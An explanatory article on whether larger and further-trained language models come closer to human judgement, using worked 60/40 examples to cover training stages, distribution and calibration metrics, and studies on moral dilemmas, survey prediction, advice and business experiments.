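# Do Language Models Come Closer to Human Judgement as They Scale?

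## What does it mean for a model to match human judgement?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. The model writes by repeatedly choosing a piece and adding it to the text. People use such models to answer questions, give advice, grade essays and stand in for survey respondents, and in all these uses the output often differs from what people would answer, prefer or conclude. Developers are building larger models and training them further on instructions, human feedback and tasks with checkable answers. Whether the difference shrinks as they do so depends a good deal on what we mean by human judgement.

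When people disagree, a model that gives one answer at a time cannot both match the majority every time and reproduce the split in their answers. Suppose 100 people answer a question with two options, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. A model that always answers A matches the majority but never gives the answer that 40 of them chose. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B the rest reproduces the split but contradicts the majority in 40% of its answers.

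### How developers train a model

Developers begin with a large body of text and a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values. The network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) at every position, and an algorithm changes the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The trained network is called a base model. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) define the aim of training as minimising the divergence between the probability distribution of the training text and the distribution that the model defines. In practice, the algorithm minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

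Suppose that the training text follows a certain question with A in 60% of cases and with B in 40%. If the model gives A the probability p, its average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This loss is 0.98 at p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at p = 0.6. Next-token training therefore pushes a model to match the distribution of answers in the text rather than to put all its probability on the most common answer. People who write a great deal on the web influence that distribution more than people who write nothing, so a base model could reproduce its training text perfectly and still differ greatly from the public in its answers.

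A base model also makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz sheet. Chaudhari and colleagues describe an "objective mismatch" between training, which captures the statistics of language, and the user's goal of getting a task done.

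Instruction tuning is the usual first remedy. Developers pair instructions with good responses and continue next-token training on the pairs, but score only the response. The model learns to imitate these responses, so it matters who wrote them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples according to Lambert, and people wrote most of them. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other language models.

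Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of responses rather than on text to imitate. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second network, called a reward model, to these choices, so that it gives each response a score r. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the fitted scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The algorithm then adjusts the language model to raise the expected score of the responses it generates, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the model would get the highest expected score by always giving A rather than B, even if raters only slightly preferred A. This is one reason such training can make a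 model's answers less varied.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. With either method, the model learns from particular raters. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow pool of labellers among the limits of RLHF, and notes that the labellers used for instruction tuning were also unrepresentative.

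Reasoning training, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no human rater. The model works through a problem, and a program checks the final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to sum the primes below 20, and a model earns the reward if its final answer is 77. For computer code, the program runs tests. The reward does not depend on what people would have answered, except through those who set the problems.

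Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented a whole sequence of this kind in *Olmo 3*. They trained base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, applied instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR in that order, and published the intermediate versions along with the data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the base stages took about 47 days and the later ones about nine. Releases like this let anyone put the same question to the same model before and after each stage. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish full details, and the sequence is no longer so simple. Lambert describes a newer recipe, popular in 2026 though far from universal, in which developers train several specialist models, partly by reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to learn all their skills. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell which stage caused a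 difference between two commercial releases.

### What "scale" refers to

Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the computation used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that each of these predicts a model's loss on new text by a power law, as long as the other two are not limiting it. A common approximation, given in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), is that computation equals about 6 × parameters × training tokens. By that rule, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with 5.5 trillion tokens in its main training run, took about 1.06 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and the 7-billion-parameter version, with 5.9 trillion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10^23. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so a difference in their answers suggests an effect of the parameters and the computation that comes with them.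 Differences between models from different companies are harder to attribute, because everything about the models may differ.

Prediction loss falls slowly as language models scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the loss as a fixed floor plus an excess that shrinks as a power of scale. The exponent is small in many language experiments. If it were 0.05, ten times the computation would remove about 11% of the excess. This law is a local empirical fit, not a theorem. It also describes only text prediction, so it does not imply that a model's answers to a survey or a moral dilemma will come closer to people's.

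Scale also includes computation used after the base stage. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, Lambert reports 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for the base model, or about 5%. Developers have since used far more computation in the later stages. A model can also use more computation while it answers, by writing out longer reasoning or by producing many answers and returning the most common one. If the 60/40 model produces 101 answers and returns the most common one, that answer is A about 98% of the time, so the extra computation makes it behave much like the always-A model without any further training.

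### Four standards

The simplest standard is whether a model gives the answer that most people give. A model that always answers A meets this standard perfectly whether 51 or 99 out of 100 people chose A.

A stricter standard is to match the human response distribution, meaning the share of people who choose each possible answer. Because a survey question has no single correct answer, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compare the model's whole distribution of answers with that of a group of people. Researchers use the term distributional alignment for how closely the two match. Estimating a distribution is a separate skill from identifying the most common answer, and *Beyond Facts* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models work out distributions from text, scores the two separately.

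Raters and experts set a different standard because they judge a response instead of supplying one. A person may well prefer an answer they would never have written, so a model's ratings can rise even if its answers match the raters' own no more often than before. If each of the hundred people in the example prefers the answer they gave, A beats B in 60% of comparisons and the always-A model does best. If a panel of experts judges B the better answer, the always-A model is always wrong and the 60/40 model is right 40% of the time.

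A model's answers can also be compared with the truth, since the majority and the experts can both be wrong. If B is the correct answer to a factual question but most people choose another answer, a model that follows most people is wrong because it follows them.

Whether models come closer to human judgement as they scale therefore depends on the standard and the metric. The same change in a model can be progress by one standard and a loss by another, and even within one standard, a different metric can reverse the conclusion.

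### Distance and spread

Total variation distance measures the gap between two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The always-A model's distance from the human distribution is ½(|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4, and the 60/40 model's is 0. *Beyond Facts* interprets the distance as the least probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, which for the always-A model is 40 percentage points from A to B.

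A model that tosses a coin would score 0.1, which beats the always-A model. The same thing happens with real opinions. Meister and colleagues used two sets of survey questions and a set of book ratings. A rule that put all its probability on the true majority answer scored 0.71 on average, which was worse than the 0.36 scored by a rule that used no knowledge of people's opinions and spread its probability evenly over the options.

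The formula does not account for the order of the options. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", a model that moves ten percentage points of probability to the neighbouring option gets the same score as one that moves them to the far end. To account for order, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of how well models simulate opinions, adds the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability by the number of steps it has to move.

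A distance of zero is also not a realistic target, because another hundred people from the same population might easily have split 55 to 45. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared labels from people and models. The distance between one group of people and another averaged 0.45, and the distance between GPT-5 and the people was 0.57. The model's result looks much less poor when compared with 0.45 instead of zero. Chance also affects the model's side. Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 draws from the exact human distribution would still, on average, land 0.115 away from it.

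Entropy measures the spread of a single distribution. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the options, in bits. The people's 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two options, while the always-A model has an entropy of 0. A model whose entropy is far below the people's does not reproduce their disagreement. Equal entropy does not show that a model matches people, however. A model that answers A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time also has an entropy of 0.97 bits, but it favours B while most people chose A, and its total variation distance from the people's split is 0.2.

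### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of being right, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Unlike opinion surveys, calibration compares a model with the truth, but it still involves human judgement in two ways. First, people supply many of the labels treated as truth, and they make mistakes. Ettinger and colleagues note that scores on some benchmarks level off near the error rate of the labels. Second, a badly calibrated model distorts its users' judgement, because people decide how far to rely on a model by how sure it seems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite studies in which users tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant.

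A figure such as "60%" can mean the share of people who choose A, the rate at which a model outputs A, or the chance that A is correct. Researchers may read a model's confidence from its internal token probabilities or ask it to write a percentage. The written percentage is called verbalised confidence, or a verbalised distribution if the model gives one for every option. Ordinary users see only the text, so they judge confidence by any stated figure and by signs such as hedging or a refusal to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its words, or the reverse.

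Expected calibration error (ECE) groups a model's answers by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of 100 factual questions, and the majority answer is correct on 70 of them. A model that always gives the majority answer with 100% confidence has one group and an ECE of |0.70 − 1.00| = 0.30. A model that gives the same answers with 60% confidence, matching the human split, has an ECE of |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.10. It is underconfident, because its answers are correct 70% of the time. A model with two groups of 50 answers, one with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy and the other with 60% for both, has an ECE of ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

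The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The model with 100% confidence scores 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. The model with 60% confidence scores 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22, and a model that stated 70% every time would score 0.21.

That last model would also have an ECE of zero, because it states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, but its user still could not tell the 70 right answers from the 30 wrong ones. A model that gave higher confidence to the right ones could have a Brier score well below 0.21, but its ECE could not be lower than zero. ECE also depends on where a researcher draws the boundaries between the groups. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful. Neither measure applies when people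 split 60 to 40 over a matter of taste, because there is no outcome to compare with the confidence.

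## Do larger models give answers closer to people's on opinions, morals and advice?

Larger models generally give answers closer to people's on moral dilemmas, opinion surveys and requests for advice. They improve slowly, though, and mostly at identifying what people tend to answer. Their answers still vary much less than people's.

### Moral dilemmas

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, participants decide which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when it is about to crash. People from 233 countries and territories made 40 million of these decisions. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) put the same kind of dilemma to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preference for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they tended to make more uncompromising choices than people did. A follow-up with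 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), found that proprietary models and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters came relatively close to human preferences.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the test to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. A model with an optional reasoning mode can count as two configurations. Takemoto preferred instruction-tuned and chat versions because base models often respond unreliably to conversational prompts. The dilemmas varied nine factors: the characters' age, gender, social status, fitness, species and number, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car would swerve or stay on course. Each standard model judged 10,000 dilemmas, and each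 reasoning model judged 5,000.

For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much the probability of a choice changes, on average, when only that factor changes. If a model spares a group 65% of the time when its members are young and 35% of the time when they are elderly, its effect for age is 0.30. If it always spared the young, the effect would be 1. The nine effects form the model's preference vector, and the human decisions give a vector of the same kind. The distance D between the two is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. D is 0.3 both for a model that differs from people by 0.1 on every factor, since √(9 × 0.1²) = 0.3, and for one that differs by 0.3 on one factor and matches people on the other eight, so we can't tell from D which factors they disagree on.

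Takemoto found that the distance D between models' answers and people's shrinks as model size S grows, with D ∝ S^−0.10. Ten times as many parameters cut D by 21%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many (2^10). The largest model in the study has about 3,700 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its fitted distance is 56% lower. Halving the distance again from there would take about a quadrillion parameters.

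The factor of 1,000 is only a rough figure, because a small change in the exponent changes it a lot. The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, and the factor would be about 550 with an exponent of 0.11 and about 2,200 with an exponent of 0.09. In a statistical model that also allows for model family, release date and reasoning, Takemoto's exponent is 0.12, so the factor needed to halve the distance falls to about 320, which is still very large.

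Size also accounts for only half of the variation between models in the logarithm of D (the power law has an R² of 0.50). A model that is one standard deviation better than the power law predicts for its size does about as well as a typical model ten times larger. The scatter around the power law appears to shrink among the largest models.

It is harder to tell whether the parameters themselves bring models closer to people, because a company's largest models usually get more computation and may get better training too. Takemoto allowed for differences between model families and still found the effect of size. Adding the release date did not improve the fit, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, too short a period to rule out gradual progress in training methods as an explanation. Companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so Takemoto used estimates from a paper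 on errors in clinical notes. If those estimates are wrong, they misplace some of the points used to fit the exponent.

The human target is also an average, mostly of people in Western countries. If half the participants had an effect of 0.6 for age and the other half had 0, the average would be 0.3, and a model with an effect of 0.3 would match none of the participants. A falling D shows that models are approaching this average, but not that they are approaching the views of any particular country or reproducing the disagreement between countries.

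Extended reasoning also brought models, mainly small ones, closer to people. With size measured in billions of parameters, Takemoto's coefficients imply that reasoning reduces D by about 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and that the benefit disappears by 1,000 billion. Takemoto suggests that very large models already have much of what reasoning adds.

### Opinions and other survey answers

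*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into one test of how well models predict people's answers. The datasets cover opinion surveys, personality tests, economic choices, moral dilemmas and general-knowledge quizzes, with participants from more than 130 countries. The researchers tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters.

Each test case describes a group, such as American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and asks a multiple-choice question. Instruction-tuned models write the percentage of the group that would choose each option. For base models, the researchers read the token probabilities instead. The written percentages measure something different from the Moral Machine test, where a model makes the choice itself. A model could correctly estimate that 60% of people choose A and still choose A every time when asked directly.

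The SimBench score compares a model's total variation distance from people with the distance of a guess that gives every option the same probability:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / even guess's distance)

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. If people split 60 to 40, the even guess is 0.1 away. A model that predicts 65 to 35 is 0.05 away and scores 50. A model that predicts 100 to 0 is 0.4 away and scores −300. If people split evenly, the formula would divide by zero, so Hu and colleagues divide by the even guess's average distance over the whole dataset.

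Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.8. Its average distance from people's answers was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a guess that assumes an even split. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which means they did worse than the even-split guess.

Within families of instruction-tuned models, the larger ones usually scored higher:

| SimBench score by parameters | 3–4 billion | 7–8 billion | 12–14 billion | 27–32 billion | 70–72 billion | 405 billion |
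|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | −12.0 | 6.4 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 27.6 | – |
| Llama 3.1 | – | −0.2 | – | – | 16.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 | −1.9 | – | 18.6 | 18.3 | – | – |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, with each tenfold increase in size adding a similar number of points. The Llama models fit this well, gaining about 18 points per tenfold increase between 8 and 70 billion parameters and about 16 between 70 and 405 billion. The other families fit it less well. Qwen2.5 gained 14 points when its size doubled from 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only 7 more over the next fivefold increase. The two larger Gemma models were statistically indistinguishable. Base models gained less from size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model scored slightly lower than the 8-billion one. Under a log-linear trend, each further point also takes a larger increase in size than the last.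 At the lower of the two Llama rates, a model would have to be tens of thousands of times larger than the largest one tested to score 100, if the trend held that far.

Much of what larger models gain here may be knowledge. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in academic subjects, but at only 0.48 with scores on a test of competition mathematics. Predicting how Latin Americans feel about their governments presumably depends more on knowing facts about Latin America than on mathematical ability. But eight models is a small sample, and models that do better on one test tend to do better on most others.

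The newest models in SimBench date from spring 2025. *BehaviorBench* (2026) covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its results suggest that the gap between models and people was still wide a year later. *BehaviorBench* estimates how far apart two samples of human answers would be by chance alone. On average over the tasks, the best model's answers were 4.6 times that far from people's.

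Longer reasoning did not consistently raise scores on SimBench. When Hu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, its score rose from 27.8 to 29.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens. They also asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which have no reasoning mode, to think step by step. GPT-4.1's score fell from 34.6 to 33.1, and DeepSeek-V3's barely changed. The researchers suspect that explicit deliberation is too rational a way to predict people who answer by rule of thumb.

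The apparent contradiction with Takemoto may not be real. SimBench tested reasoning only on large, capable models, and reasoning made little difference to the largest models in the Moral Machine study. The tasks also differ, since reasoning about what to do in a dilemma is different from estimating what percentage of Americans would do it.

### Whose opinions larger models predict

The best SimBench models did well on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, scoring up to about 60 on a set of American opinion polls. They did worse at predicting choices, such as which of two gambles people take or whom people spare in the Moral Machine. On questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy theories and the funniness of jokes, even the leading models often did worse than guessing that people split evenly among the answers. Hu and colleagues link some of these failures to training that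 steers models away from expressing objectionable views, which may make such views harder to simulate.

Specific groups were harder to predict than whole populations. When the researchers told the models to answer as people of a certain age, religion or political leaning, the scores of all five leading models fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for political groups, and only 1.2 for men and women. These figures probably overstate the usual difficulty, because the researchers picked questions on which groups differ most. However, those are also the questions on which someone would most want to know a particular group's views.

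A more controlled experiment suggests that this unevenness may persist as models grow. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) compared 85 base models that had the same architecture, learned from the same collection of web text, and differed only in their size and the computation used to train them. This avoids the main weakness of the Moral Machine study. One task was to predict how people in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, broken down by sex, age, education, class, religiosity and whether they lived in a town. Errors fell steadily as computation increased from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and computation accounted for 85% of the variation between models. The models are tiny by commercial standards, but the result is good evidence that base models get better at predicting opinions simply by learning more from web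 text.

The researchers then tested 35 larger open base models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters. General ability, measured by a set of standard benchmarks, accounted for 60% of the variation in how well the models predicted Canadian answers. It accounted for 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. A likely reason is that some countries appear much less than others in the web text. Ziems and colleagues counted how often each country's largest cities appeared in a sample of that text. The more often they appeared, the more closely the predictions for that country followed general ability (a rank correlation of 0.8).

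Ziems and colleagues are still optimistic about countries like Myanmar. The best model's error there was 0.48, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match. They extend a straight line to estimate that 83 times as much computation could bring the error close to zero. This seems too hopeful, because their general equation for the effect of computation is a power law, which never reaches zero. If their slope of 0.25 for Myanmar were the exponent of a power law, 83 times as much computation would still leave a third of the error.

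Some behaviour did not follow the trend. In a collection of psychology experiments, at least a third of the tasks looked unlikely to improve with scale alone, including some choices between risky options. On some tests, larger models do worse. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the smallest versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 averaged 60.3 points for how well they simulated people's attitudes and habits, compared with 56.5 for the larger versions. The difference is small and comes from only a handful of models, but it shows that a gain on opinion surveys need not carry over to everyday behaviour.

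### Advice

A model's advice can be compared with what people would prefer. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called STAR, which starts from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. A typical item is "I am quick to express an opinion". The researchers reworded the items as advice and used a language model to turn each one into several everyday dilemmas, with one action that fits the item and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three approved. Ten other people then said which action they preferred in each.

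The researchers gave every dilemma to each of 25 models 20 times. The models answered in free text, and another model recorded which action each answer recommended. The researchers checked 100 of these records by hand and agreed with all of them.

When at least eight of the ten people preferred the same action in a dilemma, larger models recommended that action much more reliably than smaller ones. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance, particularly when only eight of the ten people agreed. Models with at least 120 billion parameters and closed models of unknown size did better, but some frontier models still recommended the opposite action in 15–20% of cases. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people said to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking at once.

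Advice that goes against the consensus is not always bad. Another user, who manages a team that is panicking about layoffs, is just as frightened as the team. Nine out of ten people would have the manager hide the fear. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it to build trust, and plenty of sensible people would agree. The consensus is also partly local, since most of the people who chose the preferred actions live in the United States or the United Kingdom. Still, the smaller models contradict nearly everyone more often, and a model that often does so has probably misjudged at least some of the situations.

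Larger models did not show the same improvement on dilemmas where people disagreed. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured agreement as the share of answers that favour the more popular action, so it runs from 50% to 100%. When people split about evenly on a dilemma, on average more than 90% of a model's 20 answers still favoured the same action. Agreement was well above the human level for all 25 models.

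Different models also tended to pick the same side. The researchers took one answer from each of ten large or closed models, all from different series, and found agreement above 83% even where people split evenly. If each model had picked a side at random, agreement would have averaged about 62%. A user who is unhappy with one assistant's advice is therefore quite likely to get the same advice from a competitor. Users may well want one assistant to be consistent, but it is harder to defend ten assistants sharing a view on a question that divides people.

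The instructions probably made the models look more one-sided than they are in ordinary use. The researchers told them to recommend exactly one action, in no more than two sentences. Without this instruction, most models frequently replied that either option could be reasonable. STAR therefore measures what users hear when they insist on a clear answer. Even when a model hedged, the researchers found that it often still leaned one way, and users could get it to reveal this by pressing it. The people were allowed to call the two actions about equal, but they did so in only 7% of their answers, and leaving those answers out did not change the main conclusions.

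If one model gives millions of people the same recommendation on a question that divides them, it pushes all of them in the same direction, and neither a larger model nor one from a different company seems to change that much. Taubenfeld and colleagues do not argue that an assistant should instead give advice at random in proportion to what people prefer. A user who asks whether to confront a colleague wants good advice, and would hardly be better off with a randomly chosen answer.

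### Experiments on business decisions

Models also show the correct tendency but too little variety in experiments where participants choose numbers. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, reran nine experiments from operations management, the study of how businesses handle stock, queues and suppliers. They gave 11 instruction-tuned models the same instructions as the human participants. In one experiment, a manager has to order stock before knowing how much customers will buy. People typically order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one.

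Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the models reproduced the effects that the experiments had found in people. An experiment counted as replicated if every effect went in the same direction and was statistically significant at the 1% level. The Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters replicated one, five and six of the nine experiments. The Qwen models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion replicated three, four, seven and seven. Size clearly helps, although there was one exception, an experiment with four companies in a supply chain that only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini replicated.

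Experiments in which participants had to interpret one another's behaviour were the hardest for the models to reproduce. In one, customers decide whether to buy a product that they may have to wait for, and some of the other customers know how good it is. A long wait is then a good sign, because it suggests that informed customers have been buying, and a short wait is a bad sign, like an empty restaurant. None of the 11 models reproduced both effects. At a three-week wait, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model bought 1% of the time when no customers were informed and 51% of the time when some were, so it responded to the long wait as a good sign. At a one-week wait, it bought almost every time in both conditions, so it did not treat the short wait as a bad sign. GPT-4 responded to the short wait but not the long one. Simply labelling a result "replicated" or "not replicated" hides such differences,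 and a model may also produce the right effect for the wrong reason.

Even when models showed an effect in the same direction as people, its size could be very different. In a forecasting experiment, participants predicted the next day's demand from past figures, and the researchers estimated how far each new forecast moved in response to the last error. The rational value was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one. People's values were 0.59 and 0.89, so they overreacted in the stable market and underreacted slightly in the unstable one. Every model erred in the same directions, but GPT-4's values were 0.16 and 0.33, and those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama were 0.36 and 0.71. The models were therefore closer than people to the rational value in the stable market but further from it in the unstable one.

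Zhang and colleagues then compared the full distributions of answers, using the Wasserstein distance. Larger models were generally closer to people, though not in every experiment, and all of them still differed from people by a sizeable amount. To find out why, they split the distance for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, one of the better models, into a difference in averages and a difference in spread. The difference in spread made up more than 70% of the distance in four of the nine experiments. In the stock experiment, people's orders for high-profit products covered a wide range, while those of four strong models fell on a few values.

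Part of the reason may be that people change their orders more. They order more after a day of high demand and less after a day of low demand, even when this isn't profitable. In its written reasoning, the Llama model often justified repeating its previous order because the future was uncertain, and the more it did so, the less the spread of its orders resembled people's. In an experiment on how a business finances its stock, asking the model to explain its reasoning first brought its average orders closer to people's, raising them from 9.2 to 10.0 units under one payment scheme and from 7.9 to 9.5 under the other. Across the nine experiments, however, the request did little to make the spread more like people's.

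Too little spread in a model's answers can also make an effect look much larger than it is. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If people's averages differ by 2 units and the standard deviation is 4, d is 0.5. If a model reproduces that difference exactly but its answers have a standard deviation of 1, d is 2. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with published results for 25 effects and found average errors in d of 1.3 to 3.9. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. A company that used such a model to test a new pricing scheme might predict the direction of the effect correctly but expect several times the real benefit.

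Larger models are mainly better at identifying what the typical person thinks. They more often favour the answer most people favour and, when asked for percentages, they estimate more accurately how a population divides. The improvement is smallest for populations that appear rarely in the training text. Scaling does not make a model's own choices vary as people's do. If 60 people in 100 choose A, a larger model is more likely to identify A as the favourite and to estimate its share at close to 60%, but it may still recommend A to almost everyone who asks.

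## What do instruction tuning and reasoning training do to the spread of answers?

Further training usually narrows the range of answers a model gives. It also makes larger models better at estimating how people's answers divide, except on questions where people split almost evenly. The two effects are easy to confuse because researchers often read the answers of base and tuned models differently.

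### Why rewards narrow a model's answers

Next-token training heavily penalises a model for ruling out an answer that people give. In the 60/40 example, the average loss rises from its minimum of 0.67 to 1.85 if the model gives A a probability of 99%, and to 2.76 at 99.9%. The loss grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero.

Instruction tuning trains the model with the same loss on different text, so if the example responses nearly always choose A, the model learns to do the same.

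Feedback training replaces the pretraining loss with a reward, and a model that only maximised this reward would always give the answer raters prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the drop in variety to the goal of maximising expected reward. The penalty for moving away from the starting model only counteracts this drop.

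The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence of the trained model q from the starting model π, which is the sum of q ln(q/π) over all possible answers. The algorithm therefore tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(q ‖ π)

The distribution that does this best is the starting distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β):

q*(y) = π(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. If we solve the formula for the reward and substitute the result into the objective, the objective becomes β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*). The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the only optimum. DPO targets the same optimum if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

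Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026). β acts like a temperature, and when it is low, nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward.

In the 60/40 example, the starting model gives A odds of 1.5 to 1. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. The new odds are about 86 to 1, so the model answers A about 99% of the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the model answers A about 69% of the time. This is still higher than the 60% of raters who prefer A, because their preference counts twice, once in the starting model and once in the reward.

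However, reward training does not always make a model's answers less varied than people's. If the starting model had split evenly between A and B, β = 1 would have produced exactly 60/40, and β = 2 would have produced 55/45. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that the outcome depends on the reward, the starting model and the human distribution. The formula also describes the result of perfect training, and developers stop well short of that. Still, a β of 0.1 is realistic, as Liu (2026) reports that value in *The Alignment Tax* for the DPO stages of both Tülu 3 and Zephyr, an open chat model built on Mistral 7B.

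Hu and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, based on the direction of the KL divergence. Next-token training minimises KL(text ‖ model), which is large if the model leaves out an answer that appears in the text. Reward training minimises KL(model ‖ q*), which is large if the model gives an answer that q* nearly excludes, but can stay small if the model leaves out an answer that q* allows. This difference matters when a network cannot reproduce its target exactly. In the 60/40 example it can, so both divergences reach zero and the narrowing comes entirely from the small β.

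Reasoning training uses the same kind of objective but rewards all correct answers equally. Perfect training would therefore multiply their probabilities by the same factor, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a network that cannot reach this optimum tends to settle on a few correct outputs when β is small. This narrowing does little harm when a problem has one right answer, but it could do more if it carries over to questions that have no right answer.

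### Estimating how people divide

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with tuned versions of the same models on SimBench, their test of how well models predict people's answers. They grouped the questions by normalised entropy, which is the entropy of people's answers divided by the highest value possible with that number of options. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly.

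Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of about 76 to 24. Above that, the tuned models did worse than the base models. A 60/40 question has an entropy of 0.97, so it is well inside the range where tuning lowers scores.

The correlation between entropy and the average gain was −0.94, but averaging over many questions hides how much individual questions vary. When Hu and colleagues used the model, the dataset and the entropy to predict errors on individual questions, these explained only 17% of the variation in errors.

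Base models may also do well on divided questions because a model that knows nothing and spreads its probability evenly will be close to people whenever they split evenly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model scored 1.2 overall, barely better than an even guess, so its success on divided questions is weak evidence that it knows which questions divide people.

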